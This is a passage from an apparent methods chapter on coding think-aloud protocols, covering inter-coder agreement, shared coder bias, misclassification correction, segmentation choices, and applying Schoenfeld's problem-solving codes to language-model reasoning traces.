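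A simpler method is to let coders segment as they like and then compare their results on small units that both share. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how readers divide Sumerian texts, assigns each line or short block the label of the segment that contains it. Readers were more consistent with their own earlier readings on boundaries than on labels. The study measured boundary agreement with kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, so the true gap is if anything larger.

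Suppose Anna and Ben both code their three segments as calculating, checking and calculating. Comparing their codes segment by segment gives perfect agreement. Comparing them sentence by sentence shows that they differ on sentence 4, so agreement is 90 percent and kappa is 0.74. Anna codes 30 percent of the sentences as checking, and Ben codes 20 percent. But each coder labeled only three segments, so the ten sentences are not ten separate judgments, and a confidence interval that treats them that way will be too narrow.

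## What agreement between coders does not show

Suppose a student working on the cocoa item says "it has to be more than thirty," and Anna and Ben both code the remark as estimating. Their agreement shows that they read the remark the same way, but not that the code is right. The student may have been checking a figure they had already worked out. Even if the code fits the words, the student may have calculated 37.5 silently and never relied on the estimate. Kappa is direct evidence that the coders agree, but not that their codes are correct or that the coded process took place.

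Methodologists distinguish the reliability of codes, meaning their consistency, from their validity, meaning their correctness. In *Confusing claims for data*, the education researchers Hammer and Berland illustrate the difference with an oval. If coders have to label it a circle or a square, they will all say circle, although none of them thinks it is one.

### Why two coders might agree

When coders work separately and could go wrong in many ways, their agreement is evidence that the codes are correct, because they would rarely make the same mistake by accident. This evidence is weaker if something other than the transcript pushes them towards the same code. In *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, Kazdin (1977) argues that agreement figures, however they are computed, can be trusted only if the researcher has removed the biases that can produce agreement artificially.

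Shared training is the most common of these influences. A team that revises its scheme over several rounds, as *Achieving Reliability* recommends, might settle a disagreement by ruling that "no, wait" always counts as checking. That rule would raise their kappa whether or not students who say "no, wait" are usually checking anything.

Coders can also become less accurate after training and do better when they know their work will be checked. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code videotapes of mothers and children until they matched a set of model codings at least 70 percent of the time on two consecutive days. The experimenters then told them that they were collecting real data. Their agreement with the model codings immediately fell by an average of 16 percent and stayed near the lower level.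 It fell even among observers who expected the experimenters to check a random fifth of their sheets. Another group agreed more with the model codings on the two days when the experimenters said they would check that day's work than on the days just before and after.

This is a problem for the usual practice of double-coding a sample and having one person code the rest, because coders generally know which part is the test. Two experimenters had produced the model codings by replaying the tape until they agreed, so the study measured only how far the observers drifted from what that pair had agreed on.

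Two coders can agree closely and both be wrong if the same expectation biases them. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, showed veterinary students the same recordings of animals twice, slightly altered so that the students wouldn't recognize them, and gave false background information with one showing. The students scored cattle as panting more when they believed the air was 5 °C warmer than it was. They also saw more positive emotions in hens they believed were organic, and the size of this effect was related to their opinions of organic farming.

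Surveys of published research support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Kardish et al. (2015) cite a review of kin recognition in ants, in which studies that didn't report blind observation found larger effects than those that did. The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways too.

In research on test items, the student's score is often the equivalent of the false temperature. A coder who knows that a student chose 37.5 may hear a mumbled "sixty... four... yeah" as the start of a proportion, but hear the same mumble as a guess if the student chose 24. If the researcher then reports that students who reasoned proportionally got the item right, part of that relationship came from the coder's knowledge of the answers.

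Coders can also agree because they are responding to particular words, as the coders of programmers' speech probably did with cues such as "I expect." Their agreement does not show that a programmer who said "I expect" had an expectation beforehand. Tying codes to wording is one of the easiest ways to raise agreement, but it can move the codes away from what the researcher wanted to study. *Taming our wild data*, a paper on coding disagreements in discourse analysis, describes the relation between reliability and validity as sometimes tense, and this is one reason for the tension.

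Even a code that everyone would accept can miss what a speaker is doing. In *Locating design phenomena*, Matthews (2007) analyzes a meeting about a new range of refrigerator controllers, which he attended as a designer. A sales representative criticized the new design as offering nothing extra, got a lukewarm response, and then explained that refrigerator manufacturers complain about the inflexibility of the current models, which made the new design look better. Coders would probably agree easily that this was information about customers. Matthews argues that the speaker was mainly repairing an awkward moment, and that coding the passage by its type of information would hide this. He doesn't suggest that the information was false. Someone thinking aloud without colleagues has less reason to be tactful, although an interviewer is usually in the room.

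### How shared mistakes raise agreement

Suppose 1,000 students solve the cocoa item, and 100 of them reach the answer by estimating, which the test developer regards as a shortcut. Anna and Ben each correctly code 80 of these 100 students as using the shortcut. Each also wrongly codes 90 of the 900 students who calculated as using it, perhaps because some of them said "more than thirty" while checking an exact answer. Each coder therefore reports 170 shortcuts, or 17 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent.

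How well the coders agree depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same solutions. In the middle row of the table, each coder misses 20 shortcuts and wrongly flags 90 solutions, and the coders have 15 of those misses and 67 of those wrong flags in common.

| Where the mistakes fall | Agreement | Kappa | Flagged by both | Real shortcuts among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81% | 0.31 | 73 | 64 (88%) |
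| Mostly on the same solutions | 94% | 0.80 | 142 | 75 (53%) |
| Always on the same solutions | 100% | 1.00 | 170 | 80 (47%) |

Both coders report 17 percent in every row, and each coder's accuracy stays the same. The rows differ only in how much the coders' mistakes overlap. As kappa rises from poor to perfect, the flags that both coders gave become less trustworthy. Adjudication doesn't help, because coders discuss only the cases on which they differ, and in the last row there are none.

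### Correcting the count

If the researcher knows how often the coders make each kind of mistake, simple algebra recovers the true figure. Call the true share of shortcuts *p*. The coders flag 80 percent of the real shortcuts and 10 percent of everything else, so

0.17 = 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 0.07 = 0.7*p*, so *p* is 0.10. Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests, following a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. They call the share of real cases that a test catches its sensitivity (here 0.8) and the share of non-cases that it correctly passes over its specificity (here 0.9). The general formula is

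true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula is undefined when its denominator is zero, which happens if coders flag real shortcuts and other solutions at the same rate. The codes then contain no information about how common shortcuts are.

Kappa gives neither of the two rates. To estimate them, the researcher needs enough solutions for which the true method is known from another source. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 5.3 percent of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4 percent, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

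The cocoa example would have a similar problem. If the researcher checked 100 solutions against a trustworthy source and 10 of them were shortcuts, the corrected estimate of 10 percent would have a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 19 percent. The uncorrected estimate of 17 percent would be wrong, but it would look far more precise, with an interval of about 15 to 19 percent.

The rates must also hold for the solutions to which the researcher applies the correction. A researcher can get solutions with a known method by telling some students to estimate and others to calculate. But students told to estimate may say so more clearly than students who do it spontaneously, which would make the coders look more accurate than they are. Small errors in the rates can change the corrected share substantially. It is 16 percent if the coders actually flag 5 percent of the other solutions, but 3 percent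 if they flag 15 percent. When good validation data are missing, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible rates and discarding combinations that could not have produced the observed figure.

Coders also make more mistakes on harder material. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the correction to people reviewing recordings of industrial equipment. It assumes that reviewers raise false alarms on 5 to 10 percent of the clear recordings and on 15 to 30 percent of those in a group with many hard cases. In a blind test of hard cases, the rate was 58 percent. The study therefore corrects each group of recordings separately.

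Comparisons between groups need the same care. Suppose 10 percent of students estimate, both among those who got a version of the item right and among those who got it wrong. The coders know the scores and are readier to suspect a shortcut behind a wrong answer, so among students who calculated, they wrongly flag 10 percent of those with right answers and 20 percent of those with wrong answers. The coders then record estimating for 17 percent of right answers and 26 percent of wrong ones. Correcting both groups with the average false-flag rate of 15 percent widens the gap, giving 3 and 17 percent. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates separately for each group unless there is good reason to think they are the same.

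### Codes as claims about the data

Michelene Chi's 1997 guide to verbal analysis treats coding and counting as a way to make the interpretation of what people say less subjective. There is a good case for this, because a researcher who counts has to define the categories and apply them to every transcript, rather than being free to quote only the passages that suit an argument.

Hammer and Berland draw heavily on Chi's account and accept counting, but they object to articles that print a few short excerpts, report an agreement figure, and then analyze the codes as if they were the data. In their view, the data are the recordings and transcripts, and each code is a claim about a piece of that data. They compare coding with the way climate scientists average temperatures from neighboring weather stations. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same readings will get the same averages, but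 coders must use judgment to write a scheme and to apply it.

They accept the objection that a video is also the product of choices, such as where to point the camera, and say that no field has data free of theory. But the classroom events are over, so the researcher can defend the recording only with general arguments. The transcript still exists, so a reader can check a code against it.

Berland reports that she reached 75 to 85 percent agreement on codes for students' discussions, and that the codes showed an interesting pattern. When she went back to the videos and transcripts, she could not see the pattern, and she concluded that the scheme did not represent the data. Readers of an article that reported only the agreement and the counts would have had no reason to doubt the scheme.

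Hammer and Berland want authors to publish enough transcript for readers to try the codes, including both clear and borderline cases. They also want authors to show segments on which the coders disagreed, explain how the coders settled them, and account for the disagreement in the analysis by stating how much the counts might vary from one coding to another. Hammer and Berland knew of no article that used inter-coder agreement in calculating statistical significance.

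Disagreements between coders can also be informative. In a 2009 study, Berland and Reiser could not reliably separate evidence from inference in students' written explanations, so they instead coded whether each explanation kept the two distinct. Explanations that did were more likely to contain persuasive statements. They would have missed this if they had trained coders on the original categories until agreement was acceptable.

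Chi's position and Hammer and Berland's conflict less than they seem to. Counting limits a researcher's freedom to choose convenient passages, but it doesn't show whether the coding rule is right. Anna and Ben can accurately count 170 segments coded as shortcuts even if 90 of them are miscoded. Reporting their disagreements would not reveal this if they made the same mistakes. Publishing the transcripts is therefore the more important of the two proposals, because an outsider could notice that many of the "estimating" students had already calculated an answer.

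### Checking codes against something else

Blind coding removes some causes of shared error. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, which tests a tool for coding behavior, recommends hiding as much as possible that could sway observers, including the study's hypotheses and design and participants' characteristics, such as a diagnosis. When the protocols come from a test, coders should also not see the student's score or any marks left by another coder.

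The score is difficult to hide from coders because students usually say their answer aloud. The researcher can cut the transcript just before the final answer, but this loses any checking that comes after it. The researcher can also measure the effect of knowing the score, as Tuyttens and colleagues did for temperature, by giving coders the same transcripts twice with different scores attached. Blinding does not correct a bad rule, because coders who treat every "more than thirty" as estimating will do so whether or not they know the score.

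A better test of correctness is to use the codes to predict something the coders haven't seen. On the original cocoa item, students need to know only that the answer is above 30, because only one option is. Suppose they later take a version with options of 35, 37.5, 40 and 42.5. Students who estimate will have to guess and should be right about 25 percent of the time, while students who calculate might be right 90 percent of the time. If Anna's codes were correct, the 170 students she flagged as estimating would score about 25 percent. If 90 of them actually calculated, the group would score about 59 percent. This check would reveal the miscoding even if Anna and Ben agreed perfectly.

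The researcher should write down the prediction before looking at the new answers. A result of 59 percent would need some interpretation, because students who estimated the first time may start calculating when they see that the options are close together. Asking a few of them to think aloud on the new version would help separate the explanations. Weaker students may both estimate more and score lower on everything, so it would also help to check that the flagged students did worse on the new version in particular.

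Reports can also be checked against other measures of the same process, such as answer times. People should answer faster when they remember an answer than when they work it out. In *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, participants reported on a questionnaire how they solved simple multiplication and subtraction problems. They averaged 1.98 seconds on problems they reported solving from memory and 2.26 seconds on those they reported calculating. Tschentscher and Hauk (2015), in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, found that people's reported strategies predicted their performance better than objective features of the problems, such as the size of the numbers. This makes it less likely that the reports merely reflected which problems looked easy.

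Deliberately changing how participants solve problems gives stronger evidence that their reports reflect what they did. *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies* compares problems that participants had practiced with problems they hadn't. For correctly solved multiplications, participants reported remembering the answer to 50 percent of the practiced problems and 9 percent of the others. Across the study's two tasks, they also answered practiced problems faster, in 1.47 seconds compared with 2.47. Practice should lead people to remember answers instead of calculating them, so the reports changed in the expected direction. But participants knew which problems they had practiced and may have assumed they were remembering those answers.

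These studies used people's own reports of their strategies, so they help show whether a reported process took place but provide little evidence about whether coders can identify it in a transcript. Codes could be compared with answer times in the same way, and the comparison is most useful when coders' likely mistakes are unrelated to speed. A coder who hears a quick answer on the recording may code it as remembered because it was quick. The answer times would then match the codes regardless of how the student reached the answer.

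## How analysts' choices change the conclusion

Suppose a student works through a problem in twenty sentences. The student calculates for nine sentences, checks the result in the tenth, calculates for nine more and checks again in the last. Checking makes up 2 of the 20 sentences, or 10 percent. If the analyst joins neighboring sentences with the same code into episodes, checking makes up 2 of the 4 episodes, or 50 percent. Both figures are correct, and they would differ even if two coders agreed on every sentence and every boundary.

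The choice matters more when the researcher compares people. A second student calculates for eight sentences, spends four sentences doubting and then confirming the result, and calculates for another eight.

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are checking | 10% | 20% |
| Share of episodes that are checking | 50% | 33% |
| Number of separate checks | 2 | 1 |
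| Checks at least once | yes | yes |

So the second student checks twice as much as the first, or half as often, or there is no difference between them.

The 50 percent is also a poor measure of how often a student checks. With only two codes, episodes have to alternate, so if a student starts by calculating and checks at least once, checking will make up between a third and a half of the episodes. A student who checks once, at the end, gets 50 percent, and so does one who checks six times and finishes on a check. The number of checks is a better measure.

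### Worked examples in physics

Chi's 1997 guide illustrates this problem with a study of students learning mechanics. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues recorded students talking aloud as they studied worked examples and then solved problems with the examples still available. They compared good solvers with poor ones.

Good and poor solvers look alike when each whole solution is one unit, because all the students relied on the examples. *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* (Chi and Bassok, 1988) reports that good solvers consulted an example on 9 of 12 problems and poor solvers on 10 of 12. The groups look very different when the unit is an episode, meaning one occasion on which a student turns to an example. According to Chi's guide, good solvers had about one episode per problem and poor solvers about six.

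The 1988 report gives different figures for the same comparison, along with some finer ones.

| | Good solvers | Poor solvers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which they consulted an example | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 1.1 |
| Consultations per problem | 2.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Consultations per problem spent rereading | 0.6 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Lines reread per consultation | 1.6 | 13.0 | 8.1 |

Chi and Bassok describe these analyses as preliminary, so the later figures may rest on a different definition of a consultation. The poor solvers have the higher figure in both versions, but a ratio of 2.4 would give readers a different impression than a ratio of 6.

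The finer units also change the explanation, because they show that good and poor solvers used the examples differently. A teacher who saw only the whole solutions might conclude that everyone learns by imitating examples. Poor solvers mostly reread the examples, and on the first set of problems all of them started from the first line, which none of the good solvers did. Good solvers tended to look up one equation or diagram, often after announcing what they wanted from it. Chi and Bassok conclude that good solvers used the examples as a reference, while poor solvers were searching for a solution to copy. They suspect that the poor solvers had learned little from the examples when they first studied them. People who are stuck on a problem also have more time and reason to look at an example again, so the number of consultations partly measures how hard the student found the problem.

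In Chi's 1994 study of the circulatory system, by contrast, two grain sizes led to the same overall conclusion. One likely reason is that even the coarser coding counted inferences, so students could still differ by dozens. A yes-or-no code for a whole solution records only whether a behavior occurred, so it hides differences in how often people do something that nearly everyone does at least once. It loses much less when the behavior is rare, because few people do it twice.

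### Coding against the right answer

Analysts also choose what to compare a transcript with. In the circulatory-system research, one option is an ideal model, a list of the correct ideas that a student should have. Here is a short invented list:

- Arteries carry blood away from the heart.
- Veins bring it back.
- The heart also pumps blood to the lungs.
- Blood picks up oxygen in the lungs.
- Blood returns from the lungs to the heart before going to the body.
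- A wall keeps the two sides of the heart apart.

The student in Chi's study who thought that the heart cleans the blood gets credit for two of six ideas, those about the arteries and the veins. A student who said, "Arteries go out, veins come back, and I don't know what the lungs are for," would also get two. By this score, both seem to have an incomplete version of the correct account.

The other option is to work out what system the student's statements describe. The first student then has a complete and coherent but wrong system, in which blood travels in a single loop and the heart does the lungs' work. The second student has a gap about what the lungs do. Chi found that several students' ideas about circulation were coherent but wrong, which coding against the ideal model would have missed. The second student can simply learn what the lungs do, but the first has to give up the idea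 that the heart cleans the blood, and may otherwise fit new facts around it.

When coding from the student's words, an analyst who is looking for a coherent system may build one out of scattered remarks. If a student says "the heart cleans it" once, in answer to a leading question, that is poor evidence of a settled belief. Two analysts are also less likely to draw the same diagram than to tick the same six boxes. The ideal model is better for measuring how much of a lesson students have learned, since everyone gets a score on the same scale, but using that score to describe how students think can be misleading.

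### Which remarks belong together

Many researchers study which ideas a speaker connects, and their findings depend on how far apart two remarks can be and still count as connected. Epistemic network analysis, a technique for drawing such connections, links two codes whenever they occur in the same stretch of talk, and the analyst decides how long that stretch is.

Siebert-Evenstone, Arastoopour Irgens and colleagues (2017), in *In Search of Conversational Grain Size*, applied the technique to the online chat of engineering students designing robotic legs for rescue workers. A computer coded each message for six topics, including collaboration, technical constraints and design reasoning. Agreement between the computer and two human coders was high, with kappas from 0.83 to 1.00. The researchers then analyzed the same codes in two ways. In one analysis, they treated all the messages from a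 single activity as connected, and in the other, they connected each message only to the three before it.

When the analysis linked topics raised anywhere in the same activity, the team seemed to connect its technical discussion closely to talk about working together. When it linked only topics raised within three messages of each other, collaboration was much less prominent, and the students mostly connected constraints, performance and design reasoning. The researchers attributed the difference to the timing of the messages. In the activity they looked at closely, the students discussed collaboration only at the start and the end, so it rarely came within three messages of the other topics.

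Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues say that the choice depends on one's theory of conversation. Connecting opening remarks to the whole activity makes sense if they frame everything that follows, but the short window is better if people mainly respond to what someone has just said. The same choice arises when one person thinks aloud alone. A student who begins with "I'd better be careful with the units" may have that in mind throughout, or may forget it two lines later. The study shows how the two methods can give different results, but it examined only one team of five, so it can't show how often they do.

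Zörgő, Swiecki and Ruis, in *Exploring the Effects of Segmentation on Semi-Structured Interview Data*, tested more options on more people. They used 26 interviews in which patients in Budapest talked about their illnesses and why they had chosen conventional medicine alone or other therapies too. The researchers coded each sentence and used six codes for what patients thought had caused their illness, such as stress, food or genes. They varied two things:

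- They left each interview whole or cut it where the topic changed. A research assistant and the principal investigator each made the cuts separately.
- They linked codes across a whole stretch, recording only whether both appeared in it. Or they linked each sentence to every earlier one in the stretch, or only to the three before it.

This gave nine analyses. The researchers took as a reference the one that best matched their own reading of the interviews, which used whole interviews and linked each sentence to every earlier one. They then compared each patient's network in the reference with the same patient's network in the other eight analyses. Six codes can form 15 pairs, so each network is a list of 15 numbers, and the researchers compared networks by correlating these lists.

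On average, the results held. The average correlation for each of the eight alternatives was not significantly below 0.90, the researchers' benchmark for a high correlation. This doesn't show that the averages were that high, but their confidence intervals did stay above 0.70.

Results for individual patients changed much more than the averages did. The correlation was below 0.90 in 97 comparisons and as low as 0.20 in some. With 26 patients and eight alternatives, there were at most 208 comparisons, so at least 46% of them fell below the benchmark that the averages had met.

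When the analysis used the whole interview, the network of a woman with Crohn's disease linked her illness to emotions, spiritual energy, her immune system and food. With a window of four sentences, the immune system dropped out. The network of a woman with type 1 diabetes hardly changed. Judging by the spacing that Zörgő and colleagues report, each interview contained only about a dozen of these codes. They were about 8 sentences apart on average in the diabetes interview and about 41 apart in the Crohn's interview, so the short window broke many more connections there.

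A researcher who only compares the average networks of two groups of patients may not need to worry much about the window, but a researcher describing how one patient explains her illness does, and so does a teacher diagnosing one student from a protocol. The choice of window is most likely to change the networks of people who talk at length and return to a subject late.

Even group results can be partly stable across window sizes. Zörgő and colleagues mention an earlier study of engineering teams in which the statistical difference between two groups held for any window of at least four lines, but the interpretation of that difference did not stabilize until the window reached seven lines.

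### One recording, several lists of problems

The analysts in all these studies worked from a fixed set of codes. Usability researchers have measured what happens when different people analyze the same recording without one. In a usability test, people try out a program or website, often while thinking aloud, and an evaluator lists the problems they run into.

In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analyzed the same four videotaped sessions and together listed 93 different problems. All four found 20 percent of the problems, while 46 percent were on only one person's list, so the average evaluator found about half. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems. All four found 41 percent of these, and 22 percent were on only one person's list.

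Kappa doesn't suit such lists, because nobody records the moments that every evaluator correctly passed over. Researchers use any-two agreement instead. For each pair of evaluators, they divide the number of problems on both lists by the number on at least one, then average over all pairs. By this measure, Anna and Ben's checking codes would score only 9 percent.

*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies and found any-two agreement between 5 and 65 percent. The studies covered thinking aloud and two methods in which evaluators inspect the interface themselves, and none of the three was consistently better than the others. Experienced evaluators disagreed, as did novices. For thinking aloud, *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, from the user experience research company MeasuringU, reports 41 percent agreement for four evaluators who coded the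 same 16 videos.

Some of the spread comes later, when someone decides which descriptions refer to the same problem. Suppose two evaluators list ten problems each. Five are clearly the same, and two more pairs might match, such as "couldn't find the save button" and "the icons are too small." Agreement is 7 out of 13, or 54 percent, if the researcher counts those two pairs as matches, and 5 out of 15, or 33 percent, if not. Only one of the studies covered by MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* defined what counted as a match.

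Hertzum and Jacobsen blame the differences between evaluators on vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem. They say that nobody can remove these differences completely and that the simplest way to cope is to use several evaluators. Pooling their lists finds more problems but also adds more false alarms, since an item on only one list could be a subtle problem that the others missed or a mistake.

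The effect is most dangerous in comparisons, so the same evaluators should watch people use both the old and the new version of a program.

### Testing whether a finding is robust

Researchers can find out how much their choices matter by running a sensitivity analysis, which means changing a choice and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Doing this for every reasonable combination of choices is sometimes called a multiverse analysis.

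The researcher starts by listing the choices and the defensible options for each. For a verbal protocol, the choices would usually include which unit to use for segments, which passages to leave out, whether to merge similar codes, what to do with uncodable segments, whose codes to use, and whether to compare counts or proportions. An option is defensible if the researcher could have justified it before seeing any results, which rules out cutting the recording every 30 seconds. Six choices with two options each give 64 analyses.

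Next, the researcher reruns the analysis under each combination. Regrouping existing codes takes almost no work, since a computer can join sentences into episodes or drop the passages where students read the question aloud. Segmenting or coding everything again by hand takes much more, so a researcher may do it for only a sample of transcripts.

In an invented study, a researcher wants to know whether the 40 students who got an item right checked their work more than the 40 who got it wrong. The researcher then reports all the results.

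| What the researcher compares | Coder | Right answers | Wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences, leaving out reading aloud | Anna | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Share of sentences, leaving out reading aloud | Ben | 10% | 11% | 0.9 |
| Share of all sentences | Anna | 9.6% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Share of all sentences | Ben | 8% | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| Separate checks per solution | Anna | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
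| Separate checks per solution | Ben | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A researcher who ran only the analysis in the third row could report that successful students checked almost twice as much. Across the full table, the ratio ranges from 0.9 to 1.9, and an honest report would give that range.

Five of the six rows favor the successful students, but all six come from the same 80 transcripts, so they aren't independent evidence. Rereading also distorts some of the rows. In this example, students who got the item wrong reread the question more often, and the extra sentences lower their share of checking regardless of how much they checked. Van Someren and colleagues would leave rereading out of the coding. That leaves two rows that report shares of sentences, and in those Anna's and Ben's codes favor opposite groups. Both coders found more separate checks among the successful students, so the researcher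 could reasonably report that they checked somewhat more often but may not have spent more of their talk on it.

The spread covers only the options the researcher listed. If Anna and Ben mistake the same remarks for checks, as coders with shared training may, all six rows will contain the error. The spread can also be narrow because the researcher listed only options that were bound to give similar results.

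Researchers should choose the main analysis and write it down before seeing the results. Otherwise they can run all six analyses and present the most impressive one as the one they had planned. If there were no real difference and the six analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level would be about 26 percent. Analyses of the same transcripts overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5 percent.

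Deciding on the analysis in advance is harder for protocols than for test scores, because researchers usually need to read some transcripts before they can choose a sensible unit. They can set aside a few pilot transcripts for this, then record the unit, exclusions, coder and comparison before opening the rest. If the plan works badly, for instance because half the segments can't be coded, they can change it and report both versions.

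Zörgő and colleagues chose a reference analysis to limit the number of comparisons, but they say that no dataset comes with a correct one. They also warn that a correlation can understate or overstate a change, because many small shifts may lower it more than the loss of one connection that may matter more to the interpretation. It is therefore better to check whether the conclusion changes, such as whether the patient still connects her illness to her immune system, than to rely on one summary number.

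### When the answers should differ

A wide spread of results doesn't always mean that a finding is unreliable, because two results that seem to conflict can both be true of the same transcripts. The student in the opening example spends 10 percent of the sentences on checking and also checks twice. Good and poor physics solvers consult examples on about the same number of problems, but poor solvers consult them more often. The results in each pair are answers to different questions, so averaging them would make no sense.

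Anna and Ben used the same scheme and the same unit to estimate the share of the successful students' sentences that are checking. Anna got 12 percent and Ben got 10 percent, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. More careful definitions or more training might bring them together, but training could not reconcile 10 percent of sentences with 50 percent of episodes, because those figures use different units.

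The evaluators' lists differ both because evaluators define a problem differently and because they make errors. One evaluator may leave out a badly chosen color because they count only what stops people from finishing a task, while another counts anything that annoys people. The team could settle that difference by agreeing on a definition. An evaluator who doesn't notice that someone gave up on the task has made an error.

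Zörgő and colleagues make a similar point about their nine analyses, each of which they think could be useful for some purpose. The method can show that two analyses differ, but choosing between them takes a research question and a close reading of the interviews. They suggest that grouping sentences by the illness the patient is discussing may help in studying beliefs about causes, since a patient with two illnesses may go back and forth between them. For beliefs about whom to trust, dividing the interview into before and after the diagnosis may be better.

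So the researcher has to say what a percentage measures. "Checking made up half of the student's work" is a misleading description of 2 episodes out of 4, because most readers will think of time or effort. To find out whether an item requires checking, a test developer needs two other figures instead: how many students got the item right without any sign of checking and, since people can check silently, how many of those students would have mentioned checking if they had done it.

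## Coding the reasoning traces of language models

Researchers who code reasoning traces often borrow categories from studies of people. One widely used set comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education. He collected hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud over unfamiliar problems, and in a 1985 book he divided such sessions into six kinds of episode: reading the problem, analyzing it, exploring possible approaches, planning, implementing the plan and verifying the result. He found that students often failed at problems they knew enough to solve. Many began exploring right after reading the question, without analysis or a plan, and this was often unproductive.

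*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* applies these codes to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long trace before it answers. The researchers gave it mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. They coded 38 traces by hand, two for each of 19 skills, a total of 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences. They also used a seventh code, Monitor, for short remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait."

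### A sentence and its paragraph

The researchers coded each trace twice. They first gave each paragraph one of three codes: General for the first attempt at a solution, Explore for trying another approach, and Verify for checking. They then gave each sentence one of the seven codes. Here is how their rules would apply to an invented trace for the cocoa item.

| Sentence | Sentence code | Paragraph code |
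|---|---|---|
| "The recipe needs 2.5 cups for 4 people." | Read | General |
| "Let's first find the number of batches." | Plan | General |
| "60 divided by 4 is 15." | Implement | General |
| "Hmm." | Monitor | Explore |
| "Maybe we can try the cocoa per child." | Explore | Explore |
| "2.5 divided by 4 is 0.625." | Implement | Explore |
| "0.625 times 60 is 37.5." | Implement | Explore |
| "Let me double-check with the batches." | Verify | Verify |
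| "15 times 2.5 is 37.5." | Implement | Verify |
| "This is the same answer." | Verify | Verify |

Only the sentence that begins "Maybe we can try" is coded Explore. The calculations after it are coded Implement, although the paragraph containing them is coded Explore. Without this rule, coders would have to choose between two correct descriptions of the same sentence, and they would probably disagree.

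The two levels give different totals. One of the ten sentences is coded Explore, but four belong to a paragraph coded Explore. Unlike this scheme, Thought Anchors codes every sentence in a check of the whole answer as self-checking, including the arithmetic.

Coders can still make mistakes with the written rules, which define Analyze as inference without concrete calculation and assign calculations to Implement. Despite these definitions, a list of easily misunderstood cases puts "The slope m1 is (0-1)/(32/7-4)" under Analyze. The list also puts "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" there, though it looks like a check, on the grounds that it is a small correction within the work and not a separate stage of verification. A coder who remembered the definitions but not the list would get both wrong. The researchers trained their three coders until agreement reached "a certain level," but they don't report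 the level.

### Counting steps in 1,500 responses

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, applied the scheme on a much larger scale. They collected one response from each of 15 models to each of 100 mathematics problems, for a total of 1,500 responses and 410,991 sentences. They added an eighth code, Answer, for when a model commits to a final answer, and dropped the paragraph codes to make the data easier to combine. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the coding.

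They found the same rough order in the models that write long traces. Reading, analyzing and planning are most common early, implementing peaks in the middle, and verifying increases towards the end. In models that answer directly, most of the text is implementing. One model, Qwen3-32B, can work either way, so it gives the cleanest comparison. The table gives the average length of its responses in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

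| Code | With a reasoning trace | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 3,308 (26%) | 345 (13%) |
| Implement | 4,767 (37%) | 1,742 (66%) |
| Explore | 1,495 (12%) | 26 (1%) |
| Verify | 1,363 (11%) | 91 (3%) |
| Whole response | 12,931 | 2,649 |

With a trace, the share of implementing falls by almost half but the amount nearly triples, so the model does not calculate less when it reasons at length. The 11 percent for verifying probably underestimates the share of text that goes into checking. If GPT-5 followed the earlier rule for sentences, it coded the arithmetic inside a check as Implement, and no paragraph code records that this arithmetic was part of a check.

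Models of very different sizes can have similar profiles. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and 36 percent of its text is implementing and 10 percent is verifying. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the figures are 34 and 11 percent. These profiles describe how a model's text is organized, which a small model can learn to reproduce, so they are weak evidence of how well a model solves problems.

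Li and colleagues also found that, after exploring, correct solutions more often move to monitoring or new analysis, while incorrect ones tend to carry on implementing or stop. This resembles what Schoenfeld saw in students, but it doesn't show that monitoring produces correct answers, because harder problems may lead both to more wrong answers and to different sequences of steps.

The way GPT-5 did the coding also weakens findings about the order of codes. For each sentence, it received the preceding text and the codes it had already assigned. Ericsson and Simon advised human coders to avoid that kind of context. A coder that has just labeled a sentence Explore may be more likely to label the next one Monitor, and the transitions would then partly reflect which codes the coder expects to follow each other. Coding a sample in shuffled order, without the earlier codes, would show how large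 this effect is.

### How well human coders agree on traces

Four studies from 2026 report how well people agreed when they coded traces, and the results range from poor to excellent.

The lowest agreement figures come from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), which gave models arguments on which formal logic and common sense can disagree. For example, the argument from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home" is valid in the standard logic of obligation, but most people would reject it. Two coders gave each whole trace one label: formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. They read 34 traces from a model trained to reason at length and 34 from a related model without that training. Kappa was 0.29 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

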